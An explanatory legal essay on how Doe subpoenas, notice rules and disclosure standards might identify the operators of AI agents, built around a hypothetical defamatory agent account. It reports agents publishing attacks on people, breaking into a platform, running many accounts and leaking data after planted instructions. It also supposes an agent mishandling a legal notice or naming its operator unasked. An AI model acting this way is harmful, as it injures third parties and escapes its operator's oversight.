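# Doe Subpoenas as a Model for Identifying the Operators of AI Agents

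## Anonymous speakers, agent accounts and the people behind them

A Doe subpoena is a demand, in a United States lawsuit, for the identity of a defendant the plaintiff cannot yet name. Plaintiffs usually send it to a company that holds records about an online account, such as the website that carried a post or the poster's internet provider. People who believe an anonymous account has defamed them, harassed them or copied their work use it to find out whom to sue. Lawyers use the term "unmasking" for the disclosure of the legal identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account.

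The Doe subpoena developed around human posters, but some accounts now belong to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting, browsing or running code, with little human direction. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer. Someone harmed by an agent has the same need to identify the person responsible as someone harmed by an anonymous human poster, and the Doe subpoena is US law's existing procedure for doing so.

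### Suing a person without a name

American courts generally let a plaintiff sue an unknown person under a placeholder name, "John Doe" or "Jane Doe", and fill in the real name later. The plaintiff eventually needs the name, because a case cannot get far against a person who has never received the court papers. The plaintiff looks for it through discovery, which the U.S. Courts' *Discovery* defines as the process by which lawyers learn about their opponent's case before trial. Most discovery passes between the two sides, but a party uses a subpoena to get documents from an outsider. Under the procedure in California Courts' *Subpoena someone or something*, the party fills out a form, the court clerk signs it, and the party serves it on the outsider, who is then under an official order to hand over the documents.

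Federal court rules bar discovery until the two sides have conferred. A plaintiff cannot confer with a defendant they cannot find, so they have to ask a judge for permission to send the subpoena early.

The D.C. Circuit's *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* (2020) sets out the steps in an ordinary case, one about copying and not about speech. Strike 3 makes adult films. Its investigators watched BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and recorded one IP address distributing the films on 22 occasions over about a year. Location software placed the address in Washington, D.C. Strike 3 sued the unknown subscriber there and asked for leave to subpoena Comcast, the internet provider. The trial judge refused, in part because a relative or roommate of the subscriber might have done the copying. The appeals court reversed. At this stage, it held, a judge decides whether the plaintiff should have the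 chance to name a defendant, and the possibility that the defendant will later win is no reason to refuse. (Courts disagree about how much evidence a plaintiff must bring first, particularly where the anonymous act is speech.)

An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet so that data can be sent to and from it. Internet providers assign these numbers to their customers and can therefore often tell which customer had a particular one, as the digital-rights group EFF points out. A federal statute on government requests, published by GovInfo, gives an idea of what a customer's file, or subscriber record, can contain: name, address, session times and lengths, any temporarily assigned network address, and the source of payment, including the card or bank account number.

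All of this identifies whoever pays for the connection, who may not be the person who used it. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC* (2025), a film company wanted the names of the subscribers behind 29 IP addresses that had apparently been used to share its movie *Fall*. One subscriber wrote to the court that he had not downloaded the film and had discovered, after learning of the subpoena, that his Wi-Fi router had no password. Anyone nearby could have used it. The courts ruled on the subpoena on another ground, so they did not have to decide whether he was right.

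Many more people than a subscriber and a neighbour may share a connection. In a 2026 Supreme Court case about internet providers' liability, a concurring opinion noted that one IP address can serve hundreds or thousands of people at once, according to Knobbe Martens' commentary *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. In a 2018 case that the D.C. Circuit discusses, the subscriber ran an adult foster care home where many residents and visitors used the same connection, and the claim against him failed. A subscriber record is a lead, often a good one, but the plaintiff still has to connect the subscriber to the act.

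### The right to speak anonymously, and its limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, including courts that order companies to identify speakers. Two Supreme Court cases, both about leaflets, set out how far this protection covers a speaker's anonymity.

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, as written, a Los Angeles ordinance that banned any handbill lacking the name and address of the people who produced and distributed it. A city court had fined Talley $10 for handing out leaflets that called for a boycott of merchants who stocked goods from manufacturers that discriminated by race in hiring. The leaflets gave an organisation's name and post office box but named no person. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that identification and the fear of reprisal might deter perfectly peaceful discussion of public matters.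 He noted that the Federalist Papers, which argued for ratifying the Constitution, had appeared under fictitious names.

The city had defended the ordinance as a way to find the people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. Black answered that the ordinance covered every handbill, fraudulent or honest, and declined to decide whether a law limited to those wrongs would be constitutional. Justice Tom Clark, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution does not mention anonymous speech, that Talley had shown no harm from signing, and that 36 states, including Ohio, banned anonymous election material.

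In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax outside a public meeting at a school in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, but others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Although nobody suggested that anything in them was false, the state's elections commission fined her $100. The Court ruled that an author's decision to remain anonymous is "an aspect of the freedom of ...", whether the author fears retaliation, worries about ostracism or just wants privacy. Because the Ohio law burdened political speech, it could survive only if it was narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. It failed that test because it covered leaflets that were not even arguably false, and Ohio already had separate laws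 against lying in campaigns.

Neither case gives wrongdoers immunity. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *McIntyre* that the right "may be abused when it shields fraudulent conduct", and added that a state may punish fraud directly. The Ninth Circuit repeated in *In re Ex Parte Application of Gregory Gliner* (2025) that online speech has the same standing as other speech and that the right to anonymity is not absolute. For private lawsuits, a federal court in California wrote in a 2011 ruling that where a plaintiff alleges that anonymous speech is unlawful, the speaker's right "may give way to a plaintiff's need to discover the speaker's identity" (quoted in Brenner, *United States*, 2015). Such plaintiffs typically allege defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation.

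The laws struck down in *Talley* and *McIntyre* required everyone to identify themselves in advance, whatever they had to say. A Doe subpoena seeks the identity of one speaker after a specific accusation, and the speaker can ask the court to cancel it by filing a motion to quash. That narrowness is much of its appeal as a model for agents. A rule requiring every agent to post under its owner's name would be much more like the Los Angeles ordinance in *Talley*.

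### The parties around an agent

An AI agent usually depends on more companies than a human poster, who needs a device, a connection and an account. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and controls its instructions and accounts. The agent's software often runs on a computer owned by a host, a company that rents out machines. The agent acts through an agent account on a platform, the website or service where its posts appear. A model vendor usually runs the model, answers the agent's requests over the internet and bills an account for them. One company can fill two of these roles, and an operator with enough hardware can run the model at home without a vendor.

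The agent runs in a loop. Its software reads something, such as a web page, and sends the text to the vendor. The model returns an output, such as a reply to post or a link to open. The software carries that out, then sends the result to the vendor to get the next output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the vendor keeps the input, output, time, session and customer account of each such call for a limited period. These records are called session logs.

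The vendor cannot see what the agent does in the world with the outputs, while the victim and the platform can see what the agent did but not the calls behind it. Neither side can connect the agent to a customer account from its own observations, a problem Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap.

### The same post by a person and by an agent

Suppose Helen Marsh repairs roofs in a small town. On a local forum, someone using the name "harborwatch" writes that she took deposits from three customers and never did the work. The author is a former employee who posted this from home and knows it is false. The forum has the account's email address and the IP address of each login. The author's internet provider has the household's name and billing address.

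Now suppose that harborwatch is an agent. Its operator lives two states away and has never heard of Marsh. He told the agent to find businesses that cheat their customers and to warn people about them. He rented a server for it, gave it a paid account with a model vendor and let it open any other accounts it needed, of which it now has forty. The agent confuses Marsh with a roofer who has a similar name. It posts the accusation and argues with her customers when they object, and the operator reads none of it.

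Marsh suffers the same injury, and much of the trail is the same. The account still exists, and the forum still has login records. The IP address now leads to the host's server instead of a house, but the host also has a paying customer. Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they act through many of the same accounts and networks and leave much the same traces.

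An agent's vendor may have far more information than a forum or an internet provider would have about a human author. Its session logs may contain the operator's instructions, the pages the agent read and the point at which it mixed up the two roofers. But Marsh can't tell from the post which vendor to ask. Large companies have had the same trouble. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI, and the explanation came only when the two investigations connected, as Chocron and colleagues recount.

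Another difference is that perhaps nobody read the post before Marsh's customers did. The former employee lied, but the operator gave a careless instruction, and it is less clear what he did wrong or whether it was legally wrong. It is also less clear whose anonymity is at stake, because *McIntyre* protects an author's decision to withhold a name, and nobody wrote this post in the ordinary sense.

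A subpoena to the forum about harborwatch concerns only that account, and the other 39 appear to outsiders to belong to 39 unrelated people. People have always been able to run several false accounts, but the work of maintaining them roughly limited how many. Agents mostly remove that limit, because one operator can run many at once and one task can start several agents and sessions.

### Four tests for the model

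The Doe subpoena's value as a model for agent accounts depends on whether it reaches the right party, leaves harmless operators unnamed, works before the records are gone, and can handle many cases.

Even when a human wrote the post, the person named in the provider's records is sometimes not the one responsible, as the subscriber with the open Wi-Fi said of himself. With an agent, there may be more people between the named customer and the responsible party. The host's customer may be a reseller, or a company whose employee started the agent without telling anyone. Even a correctly identified operator may not have intended the harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts to leak data. The operator is then the right person to contact to stop the agent, but perhaps not the right person to sue.

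A harmless operator may be in McIntyre's position, running an agent that posts unpopular opinions about a school tax. A procedure that gives the operator's name to anyone who complains would defeat the protection that the two leaflet cases give anonymous speakers. A plaintiff may also sue mainly to get the name, either to retaliate or to extract a settlement. The trial judge in the Strike 3 case suspected this and called the company's request a "high-tech shakedown," but the D.C. Circuit found that the facts before the judge did not support the suspicion.

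Companies delete records after an interval called the retention period, and contested subpoenas can be slow. Strike 3 filed its complaint in June 2018, and the appeals court ruled in July 2020, so the parties spent two years on whether Strike 3 could subpoena Comcast. If a vendor deletes its session logs during such a dispute, a plaintiff can win the right to subpoena logs that no longer exist.

The existing procedure can handle many cases. Strike 3 filed nearly 2,000 suits in thirteen months. But by its own account it was suing fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the United States who copied its films, and the suits were easy to repeat because they all involved the same plaintiff, the same kind of evidence and the same kind of company to subpoena. Agent incidents will vary more. Chocron and colleagues think that existing methods are good enough for any single incident and that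 the problem is "throughput, not feasibility", since each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. That description of the work seems right, but their case that the volume will be overwhelming is weaker. It relies on the growing backlog of reported software flaws and a forecast of the share of business applications that will include agents, neither of which measures harm done by agents.

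A procedure that identifies many people quickly may protect them poorly. The film company in the Cox case used a shortcut in copyright law that lets a court clerk issue a subpoena without a judge's review. By the time the courts held that the shortcut did not apply to a company that only supplies the internet connection, Cox had already handed over the names behind the other 28 addresses.

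## How a plaintiff gets from an account to a name

Helen Marsh, the roofer, knows the username behind the false post, but she doesn't know whom to sue. This section starts with the version in which harborwatch is her former employee, posting from home. To learn his name, she normally needs a judge's permission and records from two companies, the forum and his internet provider. She would probably sue in state court, where the rules differ in detail, but the federal rules show the usual order of events.

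### The ordinary civil route

Marsh first files a complaint against "John Doe, using the name harborwatch", stating what Doe posted, where and when, and why she believes the post is unlawful.

Next, the plaintiff asks for early discovery, which Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(d)(1) allows by court order. The judge has to find good cause, which is easy to show in routine cases. When Strike 3, the adult film company, asked to subpoena Comcast in a May 2025 case, the federal court for northern California granted the request in a two-page order. Nobody argues the other side at this point because the judge hears the motion ex parte, meaning from the plaintiff alone. For that reason, the legal research service Midpage lists no argument from the defendant in its summary of another Strike 3 case.

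After getting permission, Marsh's lawyer sends the forum a subpoena under Rule 45. It doesn't need a judge's signature. According to the text of the rule in U.S. Reports' *Rules of Civil Procedure*, a lawyer authorised to practise in that court can sign it instead of the clerk. The subpoena asks for the account's email address and phone number and for the IP address and time of each login. Marsh cannot subpoena harborwatch's private messages, because federal law lets a civil plaintiff subpoena records about an account but not the contents of a user's communications.

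If the forum supplies an IP address, Marsh finds out which internet provider owns it and sends that company a second subpoena. She has to include the exact time of the login, because providers reassign addresses. The provider then looks up which household had the address at that time. If harborwatch is an agent, the second subpoena goes to a hosting company instead. The host's customer may be a reseller, in which case Marsh needs a third subpoena to identify the reseller's customer. Each subpoena adds a delay and involves another company that might object.

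Doe should get notice before anyone discloses his name, but the rules do not guarantee it. Rule 45 requires the sender to give a copy of a document subpoena to "each party" before serving it. Doe is a party, but Marsh has no address for him and so cannot send him a copy. Judges can order someone else to notify him. K&L Gates' *Cornered, Inc. v. Does 1-2177* summarises a 2010 copyright case against 2,177 unknown defendants, in which a court in Washington allowed the subpoenas but required the internet providers to write to the subscribers first, so that the subscribers could try to stop the disclosure. A federal privacy law also requires cable companies to notify a subscriber before they obey a court order for personal information. Websites have no equivalent general duty, though many promise notice in their own policies. Often the only address they have for a user is an email address.

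A Doe who does get notice can file a motion to quash without revealing his name, usually through a lawyer. The motion goes to the court for the district where the company has to comply, which may be far from where Marsh sued. Under the version of Rule 45 that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois publishes, that court must quash or modify a subpoena that allows too little time, exceeds the rule's geographical limits, demands privileged or otherwise protected matter, or imposes an undue burden. Objections based on the right to speak anonymously fit most naturally under protected matter. (How much evidence Marsh then needs depends on the court, and the answers vary widely.)

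The platform can object too. In a 2017 defamation case, *Yelp v. Superior Court*, a California appeals court recognised that platforms can assert their users' First Amendment rights, although EFF thought the ruling might also make unmasking easier. A platform has lawyers and experience with subpoenas, while its user may have only ten days to respond and may not know what a motion to quash is. But the platform has to pay to contest the subpoena and gains little from doing so.

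A judge can release a name under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. In April 2018 the federal court in Delaware let Strike 3 seek the names and home addresses of subscribers in ten cases, but issued a protective order in each. In the case that Midpage summarises, the judge considered a protective order because the subscriber might be the wrong person, and because being publicly linked to such films is embarrassing even if the claim later fails. A typical order lets the plaintiff use the name for the lawsuit but keeps it out of public filings for a time. Protective orders seem more useful in cases about agents than in cases about people, because the name disclosed is more likely to belong to someone other than the operator.

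Finally, Marsh replaces "John Doe" with the defendant's real name in an amended complaint and has someone deliver the court papers to him. Many federal courts hold that a plaintiff who adds the real name after the limitation period (the time allowed for suing) is too late, even if she sued Doe within it. For repeat plaintiffs, the process is nearly routine. Strike 3 filed more than 3,900 suits in 2024 and 2,277 in the first part of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker* (2025). In each suit, the subscriber whom the provider identifies can become the named defendant.

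### Texas, Virginia and foreign lawsuits

Some states let a person look for the name before suing anyone. Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 202 allows someone to petition a court to collect evidence for a possible lawsuit. Andra Group, a clothing company, tried this against Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Andra believed that current or former staff had defamed it. Glassdoor objected on its users' behalf and also invoked a Texas law that lets courts dismiss weak cases aimed at protected speech.

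The trial court and the appeals court sided with Andra. The appeals court asked only whether the benefit of the discovery to Andra outweighed the burden on Glassdoor, so it barely considered the reviewers' own rights. In January 2019 the Texas Supreme Court held that the petition was moot, without deciding what the First Amendment required. Andra had spent years on the petition without filing a suit, and the limitation period had run out, so there was no claim left to investigate. As EFF recounts, Andra argued that the period should have started only when it learned who the reviewers were. The court held that the period started when Andra learned of the reviews and did not restart each time another visitor read one.

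That ruling would be hard on the victim of an agent. She may know about the post the day it appears but need records from three companies to find the operator, and the time she spends getting them counts against her. EFF concluded that anyone using Rule 202 should also file a lawsuit against the anonymous speakers, which would make the rule much less appealing as a shortcut.

Section 8.01-407.1 of the Virginia Code sets out the procedure for civil suits that seek the identity of an anonymous internet speaker. The plaintiff files the subpoena and supporting material with the court at least 30 days before disclosure. The material must show, among other things, that the speech is or may be unlawful, that other reasonable efforts to identify the speaker have failed and that the identity matters to the case. The subpoenaed company then has five business days to send notice to the speaker by email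 and by post, where it has the addresses. The speaker, or anyone else with an interest, can object until seven business days before disclosure. Notice therefore doesn't depend on a judge remembering to require it, and the speaker knows how long there is to respond.

A person suing abroad can use 28 U.S.C. § 1782, which lets a federal district court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign proceeding, at the request of someone with an interest in that proceeding. A suit that has not yet begun qualifies if it is within reasonable contemplation. The judge may refuse an application that meets the statute's requirements, and usually considers whether the foreign court would welcome the evidence, whether the applicant is trying to evade that court's limits on gathering proof, and how intrusive the request is. *Gliner*, in which the Ninth Circuit discussed anonymous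 online speech in 2025, was a § 1782 case. A roofer in Portugal defamed by an agent might well end up applying to a federal court in California, even if she and the operator were both Portuguese, because several of the largest model vendors and platforms are American.

### Copyright subpoenas from a court clerk

Copyright owners can get a name much more quickly under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The owner gives the clerk of a federal court a copy of a takedown notice (a demand that a company remove infringing material), a proposed subpoena, and a sworn statement that the owner wants the name only to protect its copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. The owner does not have to file a lawsuit or get a judge to find good cause, and the section does not require anyone to tell the user about the subpoena.

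The Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society, the publishing body of the Jehovah's Witnesses, used this procedure against Doe, a lifelong member who studies the religion's changing teachings under a pseudonym. EFF's brief for Doe, *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Quash Subpoena*, gives Doe's version of events. In 2024 Doe ran a free Watch Tower pamphlet in Tagalog through Google's translation tool, stored the result on Google Drive and posted a link on a Reddit forum for questioning and former Witnesses. Watch Tower sent Google a takedown notice in July 2025, and Google disabled access to the document the next day. More than four months later, though Doe had not reposted the document, Watch Tower obtained a subpoena for the subscriber's identity and the IP addresses and times of the account's logins.

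At least two weeks later, Doe found out by chance from a YouTube video about a subpoena to Google. Doe feared excommunication, which would mean losing friends, family and co-workers. When the motion was filed, Google was withholding the information while the court considered it.

A parallel subpoena went to Cloudflare, which supplied a security service for Doe's website. The site held an archive of Watch Tower texts and software for analysing their language. Doe argued fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. On 21 July 2026 a federal court in New York let the subpoena stand. Of the four factors courts weigh, it found that the purpose of the use and the amount copied clearly favoured Watch Tower, while the nature of the work and the effect on the market favoured Doe, one of them only slightly. The court accepted that the software put the texts to a new use,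 but said Doe had not needed to publish them in full, because the software still worked after Doe had taken the archive down.

*Court Greenlights Jehovah's Witnesses' Unmasking of Online Critic*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the ruling for treating a dispute between a religious body and its critic as a routine copyright matter. It also questions whether Cloudflare was a proper target, since it passed traffic to the website and may not have stored anything.

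Two other 2026 rulings went the opposite way. Alireza Shafiei, who livestreams on TikTok for up to 16 hours a day, sought the names of two Reddit users who had posted clips of him, one 27 seconds long and the other seven. In the first case, Reddit refused to remove the post and fought the subpoena. On 26 June and 29 July, two courts in northern California held that the clips were fair use because the posters had used them to criticise what Shafiei said in them. Both courts added that copyright law does not count a loss of viewers caused by criticism as harm to the market. Goldman's blog also describes 512(h) as a "fast lane" without adequate privacy safeguards. These cases support that view even though the users won, since a judge considered fair use only because somebody contested the subpoena.

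Contesting a subpoena can achieve little when there is not much of a speech argument to make. In December 2025, a copyright owner subpoenaed GoDaddy to identify the operator of more than 100 gambling websites. GoDaddy notified the operator, who objected that the owner had not shown copying on each site. According to *Court Authorizes Unmasking Subpoena in Copyright Case*, also on Goldman's blog, a Maryland federal court responded that the statute does not require such a showing and that requiring one would place an enormous burden on the owner.

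In its August 2025 Cox ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that subpoenas under this section do not reach internet providers that act only as a "conduit" (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Quashing Of Subpoena For ISP Customers In Piracy Row*, 2025). Such a subpoena depends on a takedown notice, and a company that only carries data stores nothing it could take down.

By the same reasoning, a model vendor looks like a poor target for a section 512(h) subpoena. If an agent copies a photographer's pictures onto a forum, the forum stores them and the vendor usually does not. The photographer could get the forum's records quickly but would need an ordinary lawsuit to get the vendor's session logs. Marsh could not use section 512(h) at all, because harborwatch copied nothing of hers. Access to the quick procedure depends on the legal category of the complaint, so someone who has lost a livelihood may wait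 months longer than someone whose seven-second clip was copied.

### Demands from the government

US agencies can often demand account records without asking a judge first, by issuing an administrative subpoena or summons. If the company refuses, the agency has to go to court to enforce it. In 2025 and 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent many of these demands to technology companies about people who criticised or documented the work of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), its deportation agency. Some relied on a customs statute about import records.

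EFF's list of such demands has 15 entries. In ten, the government withdrew the demand, usually after a user went to court or a company objected. In three, the company handed over data, and the other two had no final outcome. T-Mobile handed over data on the date of the summons, and PayPal, which owns Venmo, took 13 days. Google gave ICE the data of Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, without giving him a chance to challenge the subpoena. EFF says this broke a promise that Google had kept for nearly a decade.

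The ten successful challenges out of 15 may not be representative. EFF warns that these demands usually become known only when a user gets notice and sues, or when a company publishes them, and a user who never hears of a demand cannot challenge it. DHS has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas for all purposes since January 2025, according to a court filing reported by Wired and cited in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026). Nobody outside the government knows how many of them concern speech.

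Notifying users changed the outcome in several of the known cases. Meta first asked the government for more detail about its investigation. EFF (2026) found from government records that on 3 October 2025 Meta told a user it would comply unless the user went to court within ten days. The affected users went to court with the ACLU's help, and ICE eventually withdrew its demand.

A withdrawal ends the dispute without a ruling, and the government can then try another way to identify the user. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) describes two such cases. In early March 2026, Reddit told a user about a summons. The user challenged it, the government withdrew it two weeks later, and on 31 March a prosecutor issued a grand jury subpoena to Reddit. Much the same happened to a user of X. Grand juries decide whether there is enough evidence to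 charge someone with a crime, but prosecutors issue the subpoenas at their own discretion, and no judge sees one unless somebody objects. Bonnie Greenberg, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg that in her 37 years only one person had tried to quash one of her subpoenas, and that the attempt failed.

Secrecy makes it even harder to object. Neither user's lawyer knew which crime the government was investigating, so neither could easily show that the post was lawful. The lawyers suspected that the investigation concerned posts about where an ICE officer lived or had lived. If so, the government may have had a real safety concern. The Justice Department declined to comment. The Reddit user's case has since reached the federal appeals court in Washington under seal. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a brief that EFF,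 the ACLU and others filed in support.

Companies have resisted subpoenas more successfully than Greenberg's experience would suggest. Whittaker reports that Reddit resisted four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related posts in the first half of 2026, and that prosecutors withdrew them or stopped pursuing the information. On 16 November 2026, four users of Bluesky, X and Meta's services filed a class action in Washington against what the government calls "Investigation 18". According to ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), the plaintiffs identify 35 subpoenas in their filings and allege that the investigation is retaliation for protected speech. According to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026), the government has until 14 December to reply, and Chief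 Judge James Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January.

The Supreme Court has made it easier to get such a challenge heard. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed an anti-abortion pregnancy centre for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. The state wanted to ask some donors whether they had thought the centre provided abortions. The centre sued in federal court, but the lower courts dismissed the case, holding that the centre had suffered no injury because no state court had yet ordered it to comply. The justices reversed 9–0 on 29 April. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had faced "one official demand after another" of this kind since the 1950s and had held that they burden First Amendment rights (quoted in Religion Clause, *Supreme Court*, 2026).

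On this view, the injury begins when the demand arrives, because donors may leave as soon as they hear of it. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stresses that the Court decided only whether the centre could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful. The case also concerned a government official's demand to the organisation itself. An anonymous account holder is in a weaker position, because the demand goes to the company and comes from a private plaintiff such as Marsh. Still, the reasoning makes it hard to argue that an account holder loses nothing until the company hands over the name.

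### The case for fast routes and the case against

Slow procedures can also harm plaintiffs. Andra lost any claim it had by spending years on a preliminary question. A plaintiff who cannot name the defendant cannot get a trial, so a demanding test at the start can protect a liar completely before anyone has examined the lie. Suing is also expensive. The federal filing fee was $405 a case in 2024, so Strike 3 paid about $1.6 million in fees for that year's suits, before paying any lawyers. Strike 3 can treat this as a business expense, but a roofer in a small town probably can't. The Maryland court's point about the 100 gambling sites would apply more strongly to an operator with forty agent accounts if the victim had to prove a separate case against each account.

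The objection to a fast route is that disclosing a name cannot be undone. EFF's brief for the Watch Tower critic argues that a copyright suit against Doe might well fail early, but by then the religious authorities would already know whom to expel. The other 28 Cox subscribers could not get their anonymity back when the courts rejected the subpoena. A fast route also attracts people whose real grievance is something else. In both Reddit cases, Shafiei seems to have been objecting to criticism, and he would have had a harder time suing for defamation.

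Much of the delay in the ordinary route comes from waiting for permission and from disputes over it. During that time, victims mostly need the records preserved and the limitation period paused, while anonymous speakers need their objections heard before disclosure. These needs are compatible, because a court can order a company on the first day to preserve the records, as a Texas federal judge did in 2010 while considering whether to allow subpoenas at all, and then take a few weeks to decide whether to disclose the name. A clerk's subpoena that froze the records at once but released the name only after notice and a chance to object would keep most of the speed of the clerk's route. It would be slower for plaintiffs with plainly good claims, but probably by weeks rather than years if most account holders did not object.

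This compromise depends on notice reaching a person who can decide whether to object. The ICE cases suggest how much notice matters even when the users are human, since the people who brought challenges had heard from the company in time.

### When software reads the notice

In the case where harborwatch is an agent, the forum writes to the account's email address to say that it has received a subpoena and will comply in ten days unless the account holder goes to court. The message arrives within seconds, but no human receives it, because the agent opened the email account itself and its operator has never looked at it.

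The agent might ignore the message. Developers try to stop agents from obeying instructions in text they come across, because attackers plant instructions there, and a stranger's demand that the agent contact its owner at once looks a lot like such an attack. An agent that discards the message could be working as intended. The agent might also reply that it has no objection, which the forum might take for consent. It could argue about the post, or give the operator's name and so identify the operator without any court ruling. Or it might summarise the message in a daily report that the operator skims a month later.

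Existing practice treats a user's silence as a choice. In its ten-day letter, Meta assumed that a user who did nothing had decided not to fight. That is a fair guess about a person who reads their own mail, but the operator of an agent account may not read the mail sent to it, so silence is weak evidence of what the operator wants.

It seems fair to hold the operator responsible for a delay caused by letting software handle his mail, just as a business can't escape a deadline because an assistant threw a letter away. That reasoning is less convincing when he could lose a constitutional protection, if he has one, and the company could easily have reached him at another address. There is also a practical reason to notify him. Unlike the former employee, who knew what he had written, the operator may learn from the notice that his agent has accused an innocent roofer of theft. He could then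 stop the agent, remove the post and offer to pay, and Marsh might no longer need his name.

A notice rule for agent accounts would therefore have to be designed to reach a person. The company should send the notice to the account's inbox and through at least one channel that the agent is unlikely to control, such as the postal address or phone number on a billing record. The notice should ask a human to confirm receipt. A reply from the account alone should not count as consent to disclosure or as a waiver of the right to object. Since a platform often cannot tell whether software runs an account, the rule would have to cover all accounts, which would also benefit human users.

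The forum may have no second way to reach the operator, since it never billed harborwatch and may have only the email address that the agent created. The court could then order disclosure in stages. The forum would first release only the login IP addresses and times, which on their own identify a rented server, not a person. The host would then have to notify its paying customer before identifying him to Marsh. If that customer were a reseller, it would have to do the same for its own customer. Whichever company bills the operator would therefore notify him, and the judge could keep his name under a protective order until the time for objections had passed.

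The court can't always require confirmation, or an operator could stay anonymous by never answering. After documented attempts through both channels and a fixed period somewhat longer than ten days, the court would have to go ahead without him. Thirty days, the minimum in Virginia's statute, is a reasonable starting point. Some operators would still miss the notice because they gave a false address or because a second agent handles their bills. The judge would then have to decide on Marsh's evidence alone, as judges already do when a human Doe never appears.

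## How strong a case courts require before they order disclosure

When harborwatch's lawyer asks a court to cancel Helen Marsh's subpoena, nobody has yet tested her story. The judge has to decide how much of it Marsh must prove before she learns who wrote the post. Requiring very little proof would let a business unmask a truthful critic just by saying the criticism is false, but requiring too much would keep a liar hidden, because the victim couldn't get the evidence that would expose the lie.

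There is no national standard. The California Court of Appeal noted in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Does 1-7* (2017) that neither the US Supreme Court nor the California Supreme Court had set a standard, and that lower courts had applied different ones. Some courts accept a plaintiff's accusations, while others require evidence. A few also let the judge refuse disclosure even when the plaintiff has the evidence.

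### Tests that accept accusations

The weakest test comes from a Virginia trial court's ruling in *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum to America Online* (2000), which the Maryland Court of Appeals' *Independent Newspapers, Inc. v. Zebulon J. Brodie* (2009) describes in its survey of the field. An anonymous publicly traded company had filed suit in Indiana against several unknown people over posts in an AOL chat room. AOL refused to name them, arguing that the company should first have to make out a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would support each element of the legal claim if nobody rebutted it.

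The judge thought this too cumbersome, partly because a Virginia court would have to decide whether papers filed in Indiana were good enough. The judge ruled that the company needed only a "legitimate, good faith basis" to claim it might be the victim of unlawful conduct, and a central need for the names. AOL lost, though Virginia's Supreme Court later reversed the ruling on other grounds. Virginia's statute on anonymous speakers, which covers speech that "may be" unlawful, sets a similarly low standard.

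A federal court in California had asked for somewhat more in *Columbia Insurance Co. v. Seescandy.com* (1999). Someone had registered the web address seescandy.com, and the company that held the See's Candy trademarks wanted to know who. The court required the company to show that there was a real person or organisation it could sue, list its attempts to find them, and name the few companies whose records were likely to help. It also had to show that its lawsuit could survive a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The court compared this last requirement to the probable cause that police need for a search warrant, and allowed the company to request discovery.

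When a court orders disclosure if the complaint can survive a motion to dismiss, the speaker's protection depends on how detailed a complaint has to be. Arizona requires only a short statement of the claim. Wisconsin requires defamation plaintiffs to plead particulars, and according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Mobilisa v. Doe* (2007), that is why Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2006 that surviving a motion to dismiss was protection enough.

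### Tests that require evidence

In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), Krinsky, the president of a publicly traded company, sued a Yahoo! poster who had called her and two colleagues "boobs, losers, and crooks" and joked about her "fake medical degree". The California Court of Appeal required prima facie evidence. It later explained that "slight evidence" can be enough if it supports a reasonable inference, and that the plaintiff has to produce only what is accessible to her, such as the statement, proof that it is false and its effect on her. Krinsky still lost, because defamation requires a statement of fact and the court read the posts as crude exaggeration that nobody would take for fact.

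Delaware's test is usually considered stricter. In September 2004, someone using the name "Proud Citizen" wrote on a local blog that Patrick Cahill, a town councillor in Smyrna, showed "an obvious mental deterioration" and was "paranoid". The trial judge applied the good faith test and ordered Comcast to name the subscriber, partly because the poster had misspelled the councillor's name as "Gahill", which might suggest an affair with a man.

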